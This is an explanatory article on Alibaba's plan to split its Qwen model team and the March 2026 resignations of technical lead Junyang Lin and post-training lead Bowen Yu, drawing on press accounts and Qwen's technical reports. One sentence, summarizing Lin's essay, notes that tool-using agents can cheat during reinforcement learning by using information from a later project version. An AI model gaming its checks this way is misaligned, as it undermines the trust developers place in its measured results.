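# The Tongyi Lab reorganization and the Qwen leadership departures of March 2026

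## Tongyi Lab, the Qwen team and how a model is built

Junyang Lin, the technical lead of the Qwen AI models at the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, resigned on March 3, 2026, and announced it in a one-line post on X. Bowen Yu, who ran the later stages of Qwen's training, left the same week. Tongyi Lab, the Alibaba research lab that included the Qwen team, was then planning to split the team into groups by training stage and data type, which would have reduced Lin's responsibilities. The Chinese business outlet LatePost first reported the plan, and Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* (2026) presents its account in English.

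Qwen began as a family of language models and now also includes models for images, speech and code. Hundreds of the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model and run it.

### How a large model is made

The argument at Alibaba was over who should run which part of the work. The Qwen team described these parts in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers the models it released in April 2025.

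Building a model starts with data. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Qwen3, the team gathered about 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as for the previous generation, in 119 languages and dialects. They obtained trillions of these by using an older Qwen vision model to read the text in PDF-like documents and a Qwen language model to clean up the result. Other Qwen models, including ones that specialize in mathematics and code, generated trillions more. The team also labeled most of the data by subject, educational value and safety, and tested different mixtures on small models before deciding what to train the large ones on.

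Pretraining, the next stage, is the largest. A model is a set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The biggest Qwen3 model has 235 billion, of which 22 billion are active for any one token. The model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Training software then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable, and repeats this across the whole collection. The Qwen team did this in three rounds, using more than 30 trillion tokens of general text, then about 5 trillion tokens richer in science, code and reasoning, then hundreds of billions of tokens from long documents so that the model could handle long inputs. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

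Post-training does that. For the largest Qwen3 models it had four steps:

1. The team showed the model a small set of worked solutions, to give it the habit of reasoning at length. It kept the set small on purpose, to leave more for the next step to improve.
2. Reinforcement learning (RL) followed, on 3,995 problems with answers that software could check. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Over 170 updates the largest model's score on a 2024 American high school mathematics contest rose from 70.1 to 85.1.
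3. The team trained the model on a mixture of long, reasoned answers and quick ones, so that a single model could give either.
4. A broader round of RL covered more than 20 kinds of task, such as following instructions and using software tools. Where no fixed rule could judge an answer, another model graded it.

Most of the smaller Qwen3 models took a shortcut and learned by imitating the large ones.

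Other labs work in much the same order. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was trained first by imitation, then by reinforcement, then by both again, with the best outputs of one round used as training material for the next. But Jingren Zhou, the head of Tongyi Lab, told LatePost in April 2025 that the boundaries between pretraining, post-training and even everyday use of the model were blurring. Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3* reproduces the interview in English.

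The Qwen team ran its base models through 15 standard tests before post-training and the finished models through a different, longer set. On the mathematics contest, it sampled 64 answers to each question and averaged the scores, because the score from a single try is noisy. Since base models have their own test scores, a company can judge its pretraining and post-training groups separately, at least in principle.

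The last step is release. Alibaba published eight Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use. A company can also keep a model's parameters private and sell access over the internet, as Alibaba does with some of its flagship models.

An infrastructure team builds and runs the software and computing clusters that all of this work depends on. The job is hard in RL, for example, because the machines have to produce attempts and learn from them at the same time. *TRACE* (2026), a fairly small academic project that trained a Qwen3.5 model, needed one software system to update the parameters, a second to generate attempts and a third to coordinate the two. Each update drew on 256 attempts. The first system learned from one batch while the second produced the next, and the new parameters had to be transferred to the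 second system after every update. At the scale of a whole model family, this work becomes a specialty of its own. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5, the generation released in February 2026, lists training infrastructure among the main advances, including training on mixed data at close to the efficiency of training on text alone.

"Mixed data" here means data of more than one modality, or kind, such as text, images, video or speech. A model for one modality can need its own full run through the stages. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech generator that the Qwen team pretrained in three rounds on more than five million hours of recorded speech, then post-trained in three more. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement, by contrast, describes a single model that handles language and vision natively. A lab can group its people by stage, by modality, or around a model from start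 to finish, as Lin's team did.

### Who reported to whom

In February 2026, Lin reported to Jingren Zhou, who was both chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud and head of Tongyi Lab. Zhou reported to Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba Group. Under Lin, Bowen Yu led post-training and Dayiheng Liu led pretraining. Binyuan Hui led the coding models until leaving for Meta in January, when Lin took over that work directly. The reporting line has since become shorter. Chen (2026), in *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape*, reported that on June 8, 2026, Alibaba created Token Foundry, a unit with Wu at its center that now includes the Qwen model teams.

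Jingren Zhou joined Alibaba from Microsoft in 2015. He led research at two of its earlier institutes, iDST and DAMO Academy. He was also responsible for search and recommendation at the shopping site Taobao and did applied work at the payments affiliate Ant. In 2025 he joined Alibaba's partnership, a select group of its senior managers. 凤凰网科技's *阿里巴巴成立Token Foundry事业部，由CEO吴泳铭负责* (2026), a report from the Chinese portal ifeng, describes him as a key figure in building the Tongyi model team from nothing. Alibaba made him its chief scientist in the June 2026 reshuffle.

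Lin's route was less usual for a head of AI research. Born in 1993, he studied English as an undergraduate and then linguistics at Peking University, where he moved toward computing, according to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026). He joined DAMO Academy in 2019 with a master's degree and worked on language processing for search and recommendation. One early project was a system that wrote personalized product descriptions for Taobao, according to AI Engineer's conference biography, *Junyang Lin*. In 2025, at 32, he became the youngest employee to reach P10, one of Alibaba's highest technical ranks. The selected papers on his website cover text, vision, image generation, coding agents and RL methods, which matches the range of work his team had taken on. After leaving, he worked independently for some months, and in August 2026 he announced Pragmatik Labs, a Shanghai company that builds AI agents.

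Yu finished a doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2022 and joined DAMO Academy the same year through Alibaba Star, a recruitment program for top graduates. According to Tech Buzz China's *YU Bowen (郁博文)* (2026), Yu led post-training for the Qwen chat models and joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, on March 12, 2026 as a post-training lead in its Seed research division. KrASIA's *ByteDance hires former Qwen lead* relayed a report of the move a day later, when ByteDance had not commented on it. Lin, Yu and Hui all joined Alibaba straight from university and worked on the first Qwen models.

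### From DAMO Academy to a billion downloads

Alibaba founded iDST in 2014 and DAMO Academy in 2017, and its researchers began work on large multimodal models in 2019. By 2021 they had built M6, a trillion-parameter model to which Lin contributed. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026) reports that DAMO laid off about 30% of its staff in 2022 under pressure to break even, and that Hongxia Yang, the architect of M6, was among those who left. Late that year Alibaba merged DAMO's language and vision teams into Alibaba Cloud and created Tongyi Lab.

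Caixin dates Lin's appointment as head of the Qwen project to the same time. Cheng reports in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* that Lin took over in 2022 after the previous technical head, Chang Zhou, departed, but Caixin reports that Chang Zhou left for ByteDance only in 2024. The dates are compatible if Lin was already running Qwen while Chang Zhou still held a broader technical post, but no source states this explicitly.

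A member of Tongyi Lab told LatePost that before the AI boom of 2023, the Qwen team had grown in a relatively unnoticed corner of Alibaba, with few interruptions. Recode China AI calls Qwen a former side project. Alibaba Cloud launched its first model under the name Tongyi Qianwen as a closed product in April 2023 and began releasing open weights that August. Employees told The Information that some Alibaba teams found Qwen so unimpressive that they kept using other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama, well into 2024 (*How Alibaba Helped China Take the Lead From the U.S. in Open-Source AI*).

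Outside developers were quicker. They download open models from sites such as Hugging Face and Alibaba's ModelScope, and many then train modified versions, called derivatives. Published counts differ mainly because they cover different dates and sites.

| Date | Downloads to date | Derivative models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | not given | over 80,000 | Pandaily |
| April 2025 | 300 million, several sites combined | over 100,000 | Pandaily |
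| January 2026 | over 700 million, Hugging Face alone | over 180,000 | Recode China AI |
| March 2026 | over 1 billion | over 200,000 | Caixin |

The October 2024 figure marks when Qwen passed Llama in number of derivative models. Caixin's billion is not limited to Hugging Face, so the last two rows do not mean that Qwen gained 300 million downloads in two months. Downloads also count copies of files, not people. Even so, 250 million of the 300 million downloads up to April 2025 came in the preceding seven months, so the growth was real and recent when the dispute over the team began.

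Many developers abroad saw Lin as the person behind this openness, but insiders told Caixin that Jingren Zhou set the open-source strategy and that it was not Lin's alone. LatePost had already described Zhou as the main decision-maker on open models in April 2025, almost a year before Lin resigned, so this account did not originate with the resignation. Zhou argued to LatePost that open models spread faster through industry and improve through the work of outside developers, and that staying closed was riskier. Former members of the model team told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that leaders including Chang Zhou and Lin pushed for open models and carried out the strategy. Most likely, Jingren Zhou made the decision and Lin did much of the work that made it succeed, including choosing sizes and formats that developers could use.

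### Where the information comes from

Nearly everything known about the inside of the lab in these weeks comes from anonymous sources. Within hours of Lin's post, LatePost reported the planned split, the new reporting lines and the friction with neighboring teams, citing several people close to the matter. 36Kr spoke with more than one member of the Qwen team and had an account of Tongyi Lab's March 4 staff meeting, with quotations from executives. Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) cites its own company source on the restructuring, so its agreement with LatePost on that point is stronger evidence than repetitions of the same report.

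Many outlets repeated LatePost's account, including TechNode (2026) and Shanghai's City News Service, which both credited it. It is harder to tell whether Yicai, a Shanghai financial news service, also relied on LatePost. In *Qwen AI Head Quits*, Zhang (2026) describes the split in nearly the same terms as LatePost and in much the same order, without naming a source, so it is safer not to treat that article as independent confirmation.

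The accounts also differ on details. Zhang reports that Yu left on March 2, while Caixin and LatePost give the date as March 4. Cheng's article for the site KrASIA, an English adaptation of 36Kr's report, and the Geopolitechs translation both describe Dayiheng Liu as the reinforcement learning lead, but 36Kr's own English edition describes Liu as the pretraining lead. Hui appears as "Huibin" in one text and "Hui Bin" in another. These differences don't change the story, but they are a reason to be careful with any small fact that rests on a single translation.

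Alibaba said little on the record. In a letter to staff on March 5, which Che and Chen reported for Reuters, the company confirmed Lin's departure, said that Jingren Zhou would continue to lead Tongyi Lab, and announced a task force to bring the whole group's resources to model development. Alibaba also said in the letter that it would keep its open-source strategy, according to Li (2026) in *Alibaba committed to AI advancement amid leadership shake up*. Li quotes an unnamed Alibaba insider who tied the resignation to changes in Lin's responsibilities, but neither article reports that the letter included such an explanation or mentioned a plan to divide the Qwen team. The closest Alibaba came to confirming a reorganization was at the March 4 meeting, where, according to 36Kr, executives defended the changes as an expansion and conceded that they had explained them badly.

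## The Qwen team's structure and the plan to split it

The changes that Alibaba's executives defended on March 4 would have broken up the Qwen team, which could build a model with little help from the rest of the company. According to Cheng, the team had its own pretraining, post-training and infrastructure groups and built language, multimodal and coding models. Junyang Lin ran all of it. LatePost, in Geopolitechs' translation, calls this structure vertically integrated, meaning that one team under one lead takes a model through every training stage and works in several modalities.

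### How the team grew

Because one team handled every stage of training, Qwen could rework several stages for the same release. For Qwen2.5, an earlier generation, the team increased the pretraining data from 7 trillion to 18 trillion tokens. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, the team also used more than a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and then ran several stages of RL.

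Qwen's range of models also widened. *Keynote Talk 2* (Lin, 2025) presented separate Qwen models for general language, mathematics, code, vision and speech. Qwen then expanded into image generation and later robotics. In October 2025 Lin announced a small team inside Qwen for robotics and "embodied AI", or AI that acts through a physical body (Bloomberg, *Alibaba’s Qwen Technology Lead Sets Up In-House Robot AI Team*, 2025). In the post announcing the team, Lin argued that multimodal models were turning into agents that use tools and memory to work through long tasks, and that such agents "should definitely step from the virtual world to the physical world" (quoted in TechNode, *Alibaba’s Qwen chief reveals new robotics and embodied AI team*, 2025). By January 2026 Lin had co-authored *VLM4VLA* (2026), a paper on using vision-language models as the basis for vision-language-action (VLA) models,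 which take in images and instructions and produce a robot's movements.

Infrastructure was the last training function the team took on. LatePost reported that until mid-2025 most of this work fell to PAI, Alibaba Cloud's Platform for AI, which supported several Tongyi Lab teams at once. PAI is also a commercial product, and Alibaba has described adding Nvidia's software for robots and autonomous vehicles to it for outside developers. *Alibaba Cloud, Qwen and our Group*, a slide presentation by Boehmer, an Alibaba Cloud architect, puts PAI in a layer above the servers, storage and networks and below the models.

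Before mid-2025, when the Qwen team needed a change to its training software, it mostly depended on engineers who also served other teams. After that, its own infrastructure team could put Qwen's needs first. The Qwen team still relied on Alibaba for computers, and no account describes how large the infrastructure team had become by March 2026 or how much Qwen still used PAI. Caixin lists Lin's wish for more independence in infrastructure among the disagreements that preceded the resignation.

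### Overlaps inside Tongyi Lab

Other teams in the lab already did much of this work. The Wan (Tongyi Wanxiang) team made models that generate images and video, and the Bailing team worked on speech. Alibaba Cloud still presented Qwen, Wan and Bailing as complementary products in January 2026, when it launched a development kit combining all three for makers of AI glasses, toys and robots, according to TMTPost's *Alibaba Cloud Launches Multimodal Interaction Development Kit for AI Devices* (2026).

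In practice, the work of the lab's teams had come to overlap. Qwen had released Qwen-Image, which creates pictures from text, while Boehmer's presentation lists text-to-image and image-editing models in the Wan family. The presentation also lists a speech generator, Qwen-TTS, among the Qwen models, although speech was Bailing's specialty.

The robotics overlap involved Zhuhong Xu, an Alibaba vice president also known as Steven Hoi. Xu joined the company in February 2025 to work on consumer products and moved to Tongyi Lab that September. Alibaba confirmed to Little Cat that Xu would research "multimodal interaction" models and report to Jingren Zhou (*Alibaba's AI battlefield sees another move*, 2025). Lin announced Qwen's robotics team eight days after that article appeared. LatePost later reported that Xu's team and Qwen were both developing VLA models. Alibaba's description of Xu's job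 doesn't mention robots, so the evidence for that overlap comes from LatePost's sources. But the job Alibaba described was already close to Qwen's work, since Qwen had been releasing models that combine text with images and sound for some time.

LatePost wrote that Qwen, which also had its own infrastructure engineers, had come to resemble a "full-stack AI lab". Qwen was still part of Tongyi Lab, and Jingren Zhou was responsible for both.

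Lin's team had tried to remove one of the overlaps itself. A person familiar with the matter told 36Kr that from 2025 Lin was working to bring together the people who built language, image, video and code models, to make training more efficient. At one point the Qwen team proposed merging with the Wan team, but the merger didn't happen, and Qwen developed Qwen-Image on its own. Neither English version of 36Kr's report gives the date of the proposal, the person who turned it down or the reason.

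Lin and the lab's management both wanted to combine image teams, at different times, which suggests that Lin did not simply want to keep the team as it was. A merger on Qwen's terms would presumably have brought Wan's people into an integrated team, whereas the plan of early 2026 would have moved Qwen's image specialists out of the integrated team and into Wan's.

### The versions of the plan

LatePost and 36Kr published different lists of the groups that would replace the Qwen team. Caixin described the restructuring without listing groups. A September 2026 retelling by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？*, adds infrastructure to LatePost's list.

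| Account | Groups it lists | What would happen to them |
|---|---|---|
| LatePost, March 2026 (translated by Geopolitechs) | Pretraining, post-training, text, multimodal, "and other functions" | They would stay in Tongyi Lab, with a smaller remit for Lin |
| 36Kr, March 2026 (adapted by Cheng) | Pretraining, post-training, visual understanding, image generation | They would merge with other teams in the lab, including Wan and Bailing |
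| Caixin, March 2026 | None | The lab would "spin off" Qwen |
| 字母榜, September 2026 | Pretraining, post-training, text, multimodal, infrastructure | They would become relatively independent departments |

LatePost and 36Kr agree on the main point of the plan. Pretraining and post-training would become separate groups, and people working on different modalities would also go to different groups. This is a horizontal split, with each group covering one function. The two outlets had their own sources, so their agreement makes the account somewhat more credible. Zhang lists the same four groups as LatePost and may have taken them from there.

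The two accounts differ most on the merger. 36Kr reports that Qwen's groups would join their counterparts elsewhere in the lab, which would end the duplication with Wan and Bailing. LatePost reports that the Qwen team would be divided and discusses the overlaps at length, but does not mention a merger. The accounts are compatible if LatePost's sources described only the first half of the change.

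Both lists are probably incomplete. LatePost's ends with the equivalent of "and so on." 36Kr names Bailing as a merger partner but lists no speech group that could join it. Neither outlet says where the coding models or the robotics team would go. 字母榜 includes infrastructure but cites no source for it and published its article six months after the event, so the article is weaker evidence than the March reports.

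Caixin's phrase "spin off" is harder to reconcile with LatePost's account, in which every group stays in Tongyi Lab, because spinning off a team usually means making it a separate unit or company. The phrase comes from an AI-generated summary that Caixin publishes alongside its article, and it may be a loose rendering of "split up".

Alibaba published no chart of the new structure. None of the accounts gives a date for the change, and they name a likely head only for the post-training group.

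### Stages and modalities

Some groups on these lists cover a training stage and others cover a modality, but nearly every model involves both. In a lab with separate pretraining, post-training and multimodal groups, it isn't obvious which group would build a model that reads images.

The pretraining group might train every base model in the lab, with the text and multimodal groups supplying data and tests. Or it might train only the main language models, while the multimodal group trains its own models from start to finish. In that case, the multimodal group would be a smaller version of the old Qwen team, and the split would have ended integration only for the language models. LatePost notes that ByteDance organizes its main Doubao models by training stage, but does not report that Alibaba meant to copy this structure.

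Some of Qwen's work would have been easier to split off than the rest. The Qwen3-TTS speech generator had its own pretraining and post-training, so the lab could have moved the whole project to Bailing. Qwen-Image was also a separate model. Qwen3.5 would have been harder to assign because it handled text and images in a single model, so a text group and a multimodal group would both have had a claim on it.

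### One release under both structures

An invented example illustrates how the split could have changed daily work. No source describes a release in these terms.

A model that reads both text and images, like those in the Qwen3.5 series, matters to specialists in both. *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open weights MoE performers* summarizes published tests in which the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model beat an OpenAI language model more than ten times its size on most language tests outside reasoning and coding. It also beat small models from OpenAI and Google on most vision tests. Improving one set of scores can lower the other, so someone has to decide how to balance them.

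The table assumes that the lab adopts LatePost's list of groups and that the pretraining group trains all the base models. This release has five handovers, counting one each time work passes from one set of specialists to another. The last two columns give the lowest-ranking manager with authority over both sides of each handover.

| Handover | A dispute that could arise | Old structure | Planned structure |
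|---|---|---|---|
| Text specialists pass their data to pretraining | How much of the data should be code | Lin | Jingren Zhou |
| Vision specialists pass their images to pretraining | How much training to spend on images instead of text | Lin | Jingren Zhou |
| Infrastructure engineers pass the training system to pretraining | Whether to delay the run in order to fix a slow component | Lin | Unclear |
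| Pretraining passes the base model to post-training | Whether to correct a weakness with more pretraining or more RL | Lin | Jingren Zhou |
| Post-training passes the finished model to the text and vision specialists for testing | Whether to accept worse image reading for better coding | Lin | Jingren Zhou |

The work requires the same five handovers under both structures. Under the old structure, all five happened inside Lin's team. Under the planned one, at least four would cross from one group to another, and Jingren Zhou, the groups' first common manager, would settle any disputes. The infrastructure handover depends on where the engineers went. If they became a group in Tongyi Lab, as 字母榜 reports, Zhou would settle disputes over that handover too. If the work returned to PAI, Qwen would share engineers with other teams again, as it did before mid-2025.

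In 36Kr's version of the plan, Qwen's image generation specialists would be in a merged group with Wan, which had its own models to finish. If the new model also had to generate images, its release would require a sixth handover, to people working to a different deadline.

Engineers settle most disagreements of this sort among themselves, so only a few would need a manager. But those few could create a lot of extra work. If the post-training team found a weakness late and the base model needed more pretraining, the work would have to pass between the two teams twice more. Zhou was also chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud and couldn't follow each model as closely as Lin had. The lab could have reduced the problem by naming one person to lead each release, with authority over everyone who worked on it. None of the accounts mentions such a role.

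### What each manager stood to lose or gain

LatePost reported that the plan reduced Lin's responsibilities. City News Service's *Tech Chief of Alibaba's Qwen Team Abruptly Steps Down* (2026), which credits LatePost, describes them as "significantly reduced". Before the change, Lin was responsible for all training stages and for language, vision, code, image, speech and robotics models. No outlet reported which of these Lin would have kept.

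Lin might have lost computing power as well as people. Recode China AI inferred that if Lin ended up with one part of a restructured Qwen, Lin's access to computing power would shrink in proportion. That is plausible, since a manager responsible for one stage has fewer grounds for requesting machines than one responsible for whole models.

There is less evidence about Bowen Yu. The Qwen chat models developed under Yu repeatedly placed in the global top ten on LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, according to Tech Buzz China and AI Proem (2026). No account states that the plan took post-training away from Yu. This is inferred mainly from reports by LatePost and Zhang that the work would pass to Hao Zhou, a researcher from Google DeepMind who had joined Alibaba early in the year and who reported directly to Jingren Zhou, bypassing Lin. TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen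 post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026) reported that Hao Zhou was still Qwen's post-training chief in November 2026 and that the Qwen team had threatened to sue a publisher that claimed otherwise.

However, a company also has to replace someone who resigns, so the appointment of a successor does not prove that Yu had already lost the job. *消息称刘大一恒将出任阿里千问大模型新负责人* (杨, 2026) cites LatePost as reporting that, after Lin left, Dayiheng Liu ran pretraining and was also acting head of post-training and coding, which differs from the first reports. If that is right, Hao Zhou did not simply take over Yu's role in March. Yu may well have expected a smaller role, but the public evidence doesn't establish that.

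Other managers stood to gain. Jingren Zhou would have directly controlled each group, with no overall Qwen lead in between. The heads of Wan and Bailing would probably have gained staff under 36Kr's version of the plan. Liu could have moved from a position under Lin to one directly under Jingren Zhou, if Liu kept pretraining. Liu evidently still had doubts about the plan, having spoken for the Qwen members who questioned executives about it on March 4.

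### The case for the split

Alibaba never published a detailed argument for the plan. Fang Jiang, its chief people officer, told staff at the March 4 meeting that the purpose was to bring in more talent and provide more resources. Any other reasons have to be inferred from the state of the lab.

The most obvious reason to merge the lab's two image teams is to avoid duplicated work. Each team may collect data, pay for its own experiments and solve the same problems separately. Merging them would leave one larger team with a single plan. The lab had recently made a similar decision when it transferred Xu in September 2025. Insiders told Little Cat that this was a normal internal move to concentrate resources on basic models instead of spreading them over many applications.

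Shared computing and infrastructure would be another gain. A lab head who assigns machines to every group can move them to whichever project needs them most. Engineers who serve the whole lab can also give Wan and Bailing an improvement in the training software as soon as Qwen has it. Consistent with this, executives said at the March 4 meeting that Alibaba would coordinate model development and infrastructure across the whole company.

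The plan might also have helped with hiring. A senior researcher from another company is more likely to accept a job in charge of post-training across a lab than one two levels down in a team. Many recruits would already know this arrangement, because separate pretraining and post-training groups are common in the industry. Caixin gives Meta as an example.

Duplicated work did not justify separating Qwen's pretraining from its post-training. The duplication was in images, speech, robotics and infrastructure, and no account mentions a second team in Tongyi Lab that was pretraining or post-training a main language model. The lab could therefore have moved Qwen's image, speech and robotics people to the neighboring teams and kept the language model's pretraining and post-training together under Lin. The best available justification for separating the two is the need for specialists, but doing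 so would have put more boundaries between people whom Lin thought should work more closely together.

LatePost and Recode China AI both observed that companies usually reorganize their model teams after a clear setback, but Qwen's reputation and morale were both fairly strong. A company can have good reasons to reorganize before it gets into trouble, particularly when a team has outgrown its original job, but staff who see no failure will want a fuller explanation than Qwen's staff got. Several employees told 36Kr that the lack of communication had added to the tension.

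Cheng puts the core Qwen team at slightly more than 100 people and Tongyi Lab's model teams, including Qwen, at a few hundred. Splitting Qwen alone evenly into four groups would have left about 25 people in each, a small number for deep specialization. Groups drawn from the whole lab could have been several times larger. The managerial case is therefore much stronger if 36Kr was right about the mergers than if the lab meant only to divide the Qwen team.

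## The technical disagreement over integrated and separate teams

Separating Qwen's pretraining from its post-training went against Junyang Lin's view of where the technology was heading. LatePost, as translated by Geopolitechs, reported that Lin had argued repeatedly over the previous year that the people responsible for pretraining, post-training and infrastructure should work more closely together and communicate more. Caixin gives a similar account and contrasts Lin's position with an industry trend toward separating the two stages, citing ByteDance's Doubao models as an example. Caixin's AI-generated digest also agrees with LatePost on this point, though it gives two wrong years for the resignation.

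The dispute combined a technical question with a managerial one. The technical question is whether changing one stage of training affects the results of another, which researchers have tested. The managerial question is whether people whose work affects each other's need to share a boss. A lab head could answer yes to one and no to the other.

### Lin's case in his own words

In public, Lin talked about models much more than about teams. According to the transcript in AI Engineer's *The Future of Qwen*, he told a conference in 2025 that, despite what others thought, there was "still much room in pre-training", because the Qwen team had not yet used a lot of the good data available and had not cleaned other data well enough. He also suggested that pretraining might one day include RL. A lab that did this would find it hard to separate the work of its pretraining and post-training groups.

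Lin was more direct about infrastructure at a Beijing summit on January 10, 2026, less than two months before resigning. In Geopolitechs' transcript, *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), he said that RL was still at an early stage because nobody had fully scaled up the computing behind it, and that infrastructure remained a bottleneck worldwide. In ChinaTalk's separate translation of the event, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he said infrastructure should matter to Chinese labs in particular because a lab short of computing power has to design its algorithms and infrastructure together, while a very rich one has little incentive to. By Lin's reasoning, this part of the case for integration would weaken if Alibaba provided the extra resources its executives promised in March.

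He also told a story about what happens when teams don't understand each other. In 2021, Alibaba's chip designers asked him whether AI models would still be multimodal and still use the Transformer, the standard design for language models, in three years, which was how long a chip took to bring out. Lin replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Neither side could follow the other's explanations, and the company missed a chance to design a chip and a model together. Lin said he regretted not pushing harder. But chip design is much further from model training than post-training is from pretraining, so the story is weak evidence about the 2026 plan.

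At the same event, Lin praised the idea that researchers should act as product managers and build things from start to finish. The two translations differ on whether he heard it from Google DeepMind or from Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup.

Lin gave a fuller argument in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, an essay he published in March 2026, after leaving Alibaba. The essay is about the move from models that reason about a question to agents that act, check the result and try again. It doesn't mention the reorganization, and because he wrote it after the dispute, it is weaker evidence than his earlier talks of what he argued inside the company.

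According to the essay, this move makes infrastructure harder. When a model practices on math problems, each attempt is self-contained and easy to check, but an agent uses browsers, terminals and other software that become part of the training system. In Lin's example, a coding agent writes a program and waits while a test system runs it. The machines that generate attempts stall, the machines that update the model run out of finished attempts to train on, and expensive chips do far less work than they could. Agents with tools can also cheat in new ways, for instance by using information from a later version of the project they are supposed to fix.

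Lin's remedy for the delays is software that lets generation and training run more independently. The people who build it need to understand both the training tasks and the computing cluster, which is presumably why he wanted infrastructure engineers on his own team.

### How the stages of Qwen3 depended on each other

The Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* supports the claim that training steps affect one another. It describes a post-training process in which almost every step depends on the model that the previous step produced.

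The team first chose problems for the worked solutions that introduce a model to long reasoning, removing those that an older Qwen model could answer without reasoning at length. Another older model, QwQ-32B, then generated candidate solutions, and the team discarded any with wrong answers, obvious guesswork or heavy repetition. For the RL step that followed, the team wanted problems as hard as possible but still within reach of the model trained on these solutions. A different starting model would probably have needed different problems.

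The third step, which taught the model to give both long and quick answers, relied on the second even more directly. Further training can damage a skill a model already has, so the team protected the reasoning skill by having the RL-trained model write its own reasoning examples and mixing the good ones with quick answers. The model could then also give a reasonable answer when someone cut its reasoning short, although the team had never trained it to do so. This let users limit how long it reasoned.

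But all of these links are inside post-training, which the plan, as LatePost described it, would have kept in one group. Fewer links crossed the boundary it would have created between pretraining and post-training. One was the second round of pretraining, which added science, code and reasoning data to prepare the model for the first steps of post-training. Another was the use of older Qwen models to generate some of the text for Qwen3's pretraining. That link doesn't require close contact, because a post-training group can give the pretraining group a finished model to run.

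The boundary matters more when something has to change. According to Geopolitechs, Jie Tang, chief scientist of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, complained at the January summit that it was inefficient to retrain a base model and then repeat its RL each time.

Qwen reduced this burden for its smaller models with distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. Two of the eight Qwen3 models went through all four steps. The other six were first trained on answers written by larger models. Each then generated its own answers, and the team adjusted it to bring its probabilities for possible next tokens closer to those of a large Qwen3 model. This took a tenth of the computing time of the four-step process and gave better results. It supports separate teams as much as integrated ones, because one group's finished work was used to train six other models.

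### Why Qwen went back to separate models

Qwen3's most prominent feature was a single model that could either reason at length or answer at once, but the team gave this up within three months. On July 30, 2025, Qwen released a new reasoning version of one of its models, a day after releasing a version that answered directly. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called the change a reversal. He gave both versions his usual test, drawing a pelican on a bicycle, and found that the reasoning model planned the picture carefully but drew it worse than the direct-answer model.

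In the essay, Lin explains that the two kinds of behavior need conflicting training data. Business customers who use a model to label text or extract facts from thousands of documents want short, cheap answers in a fixed format, while hard problems require a model to use more tokens and explore several approaches. If a team mixes the two kinds of data carelessly, Lin writes, the result is "usually mediocre in both directions", with bloated, indecisive reasoning and quick answers that are less reliable and more expensive. He admits that Qwen didn't get everything right. Many customers still wanted cheap, direct answers for large batches of work, so the team separated the models again.

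The new reasoning models scored higher. According to Qwen's model card, the largest one rose from 71.1 to 81.1 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and from 82.8 to 84.4 on the broader MMLU-Pro. However, the team had also spent three more months improving the model's reasoning and had let it reason for longer, so separation can't explain all of the improvement. Lin notes that Anthropic, Zhipu and DeepSeek, by contrast, all released models that combined the two modes.

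This episode complicates the case for integration. Long reasoning and quick answers strongly affected each other, and Qwen responded by separating them. Lin writes that separate models let teams solve the data and training problems of each mode "more cleanly", which is close to the usual argument for specialized groups. But both kinds of model remained under one lead, who could compare them and change course quickly. An integrated team made the original mistake and corrected it, and it is impossible to tell whether a divided lab would have done either.

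### How pretraining affects later reinforcement learning

The strongest evidence about the boundary between pretraining and post-training comes from outside Alibaba. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used the same RL program to train two small base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on the same math problems, with 16 attempts at each problem and up to 4,096 tokens per attempt. Qwen improved substantially on tests ranging from simple to difficult. Llama barely improved, and got worse on one set of grade-school word problems. It typically gave a final answer immediately and then repeated itself until it reached the token limit.

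The researchers suspected that the difference came from pretraining. To test this, they added a stage called mid-training, in which a base model is trained on selected data before RL. In most experiments, they trained Llama on 20 billion extra tokens. One refined collection of mathematical web pages led to large gains in the later RL, while another mathematical collection made little difference.

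Adding long worked solutions helped further, but it also made the model's answers suddenly become much longer during RL, and its scores fell. The researchers fixed this in the RL stage by rewording the instructions and raising the maximum answer length in steps from 2,048 tokens to 8,192. In a lab with separate groups, one group would have had to solve a problem created by another group's choice of data.

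Some of these effects did not appear in tests of the base models. Versions of Llama trained on 70 billion and 100 billion extra tokens had similar scores before RL, but the one trained on 100 billion did better afterward. The same thing happened with the final models, which were trained on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text and then on 20 billion more from a mixture containing long worked solutions, short ones or both.

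| 3-billion-parameter model | Average on four math tests before RL | Result after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 10.6 | Below the long-solution model |
| Llama with short solutions | 25.5 | Slightly below the long-solution model |
| Llama with both kinds | 27.3 | Slightly below the long-solution model |
| Llama with long solutions | 23.5 | Level with Qwen2.5-3B |

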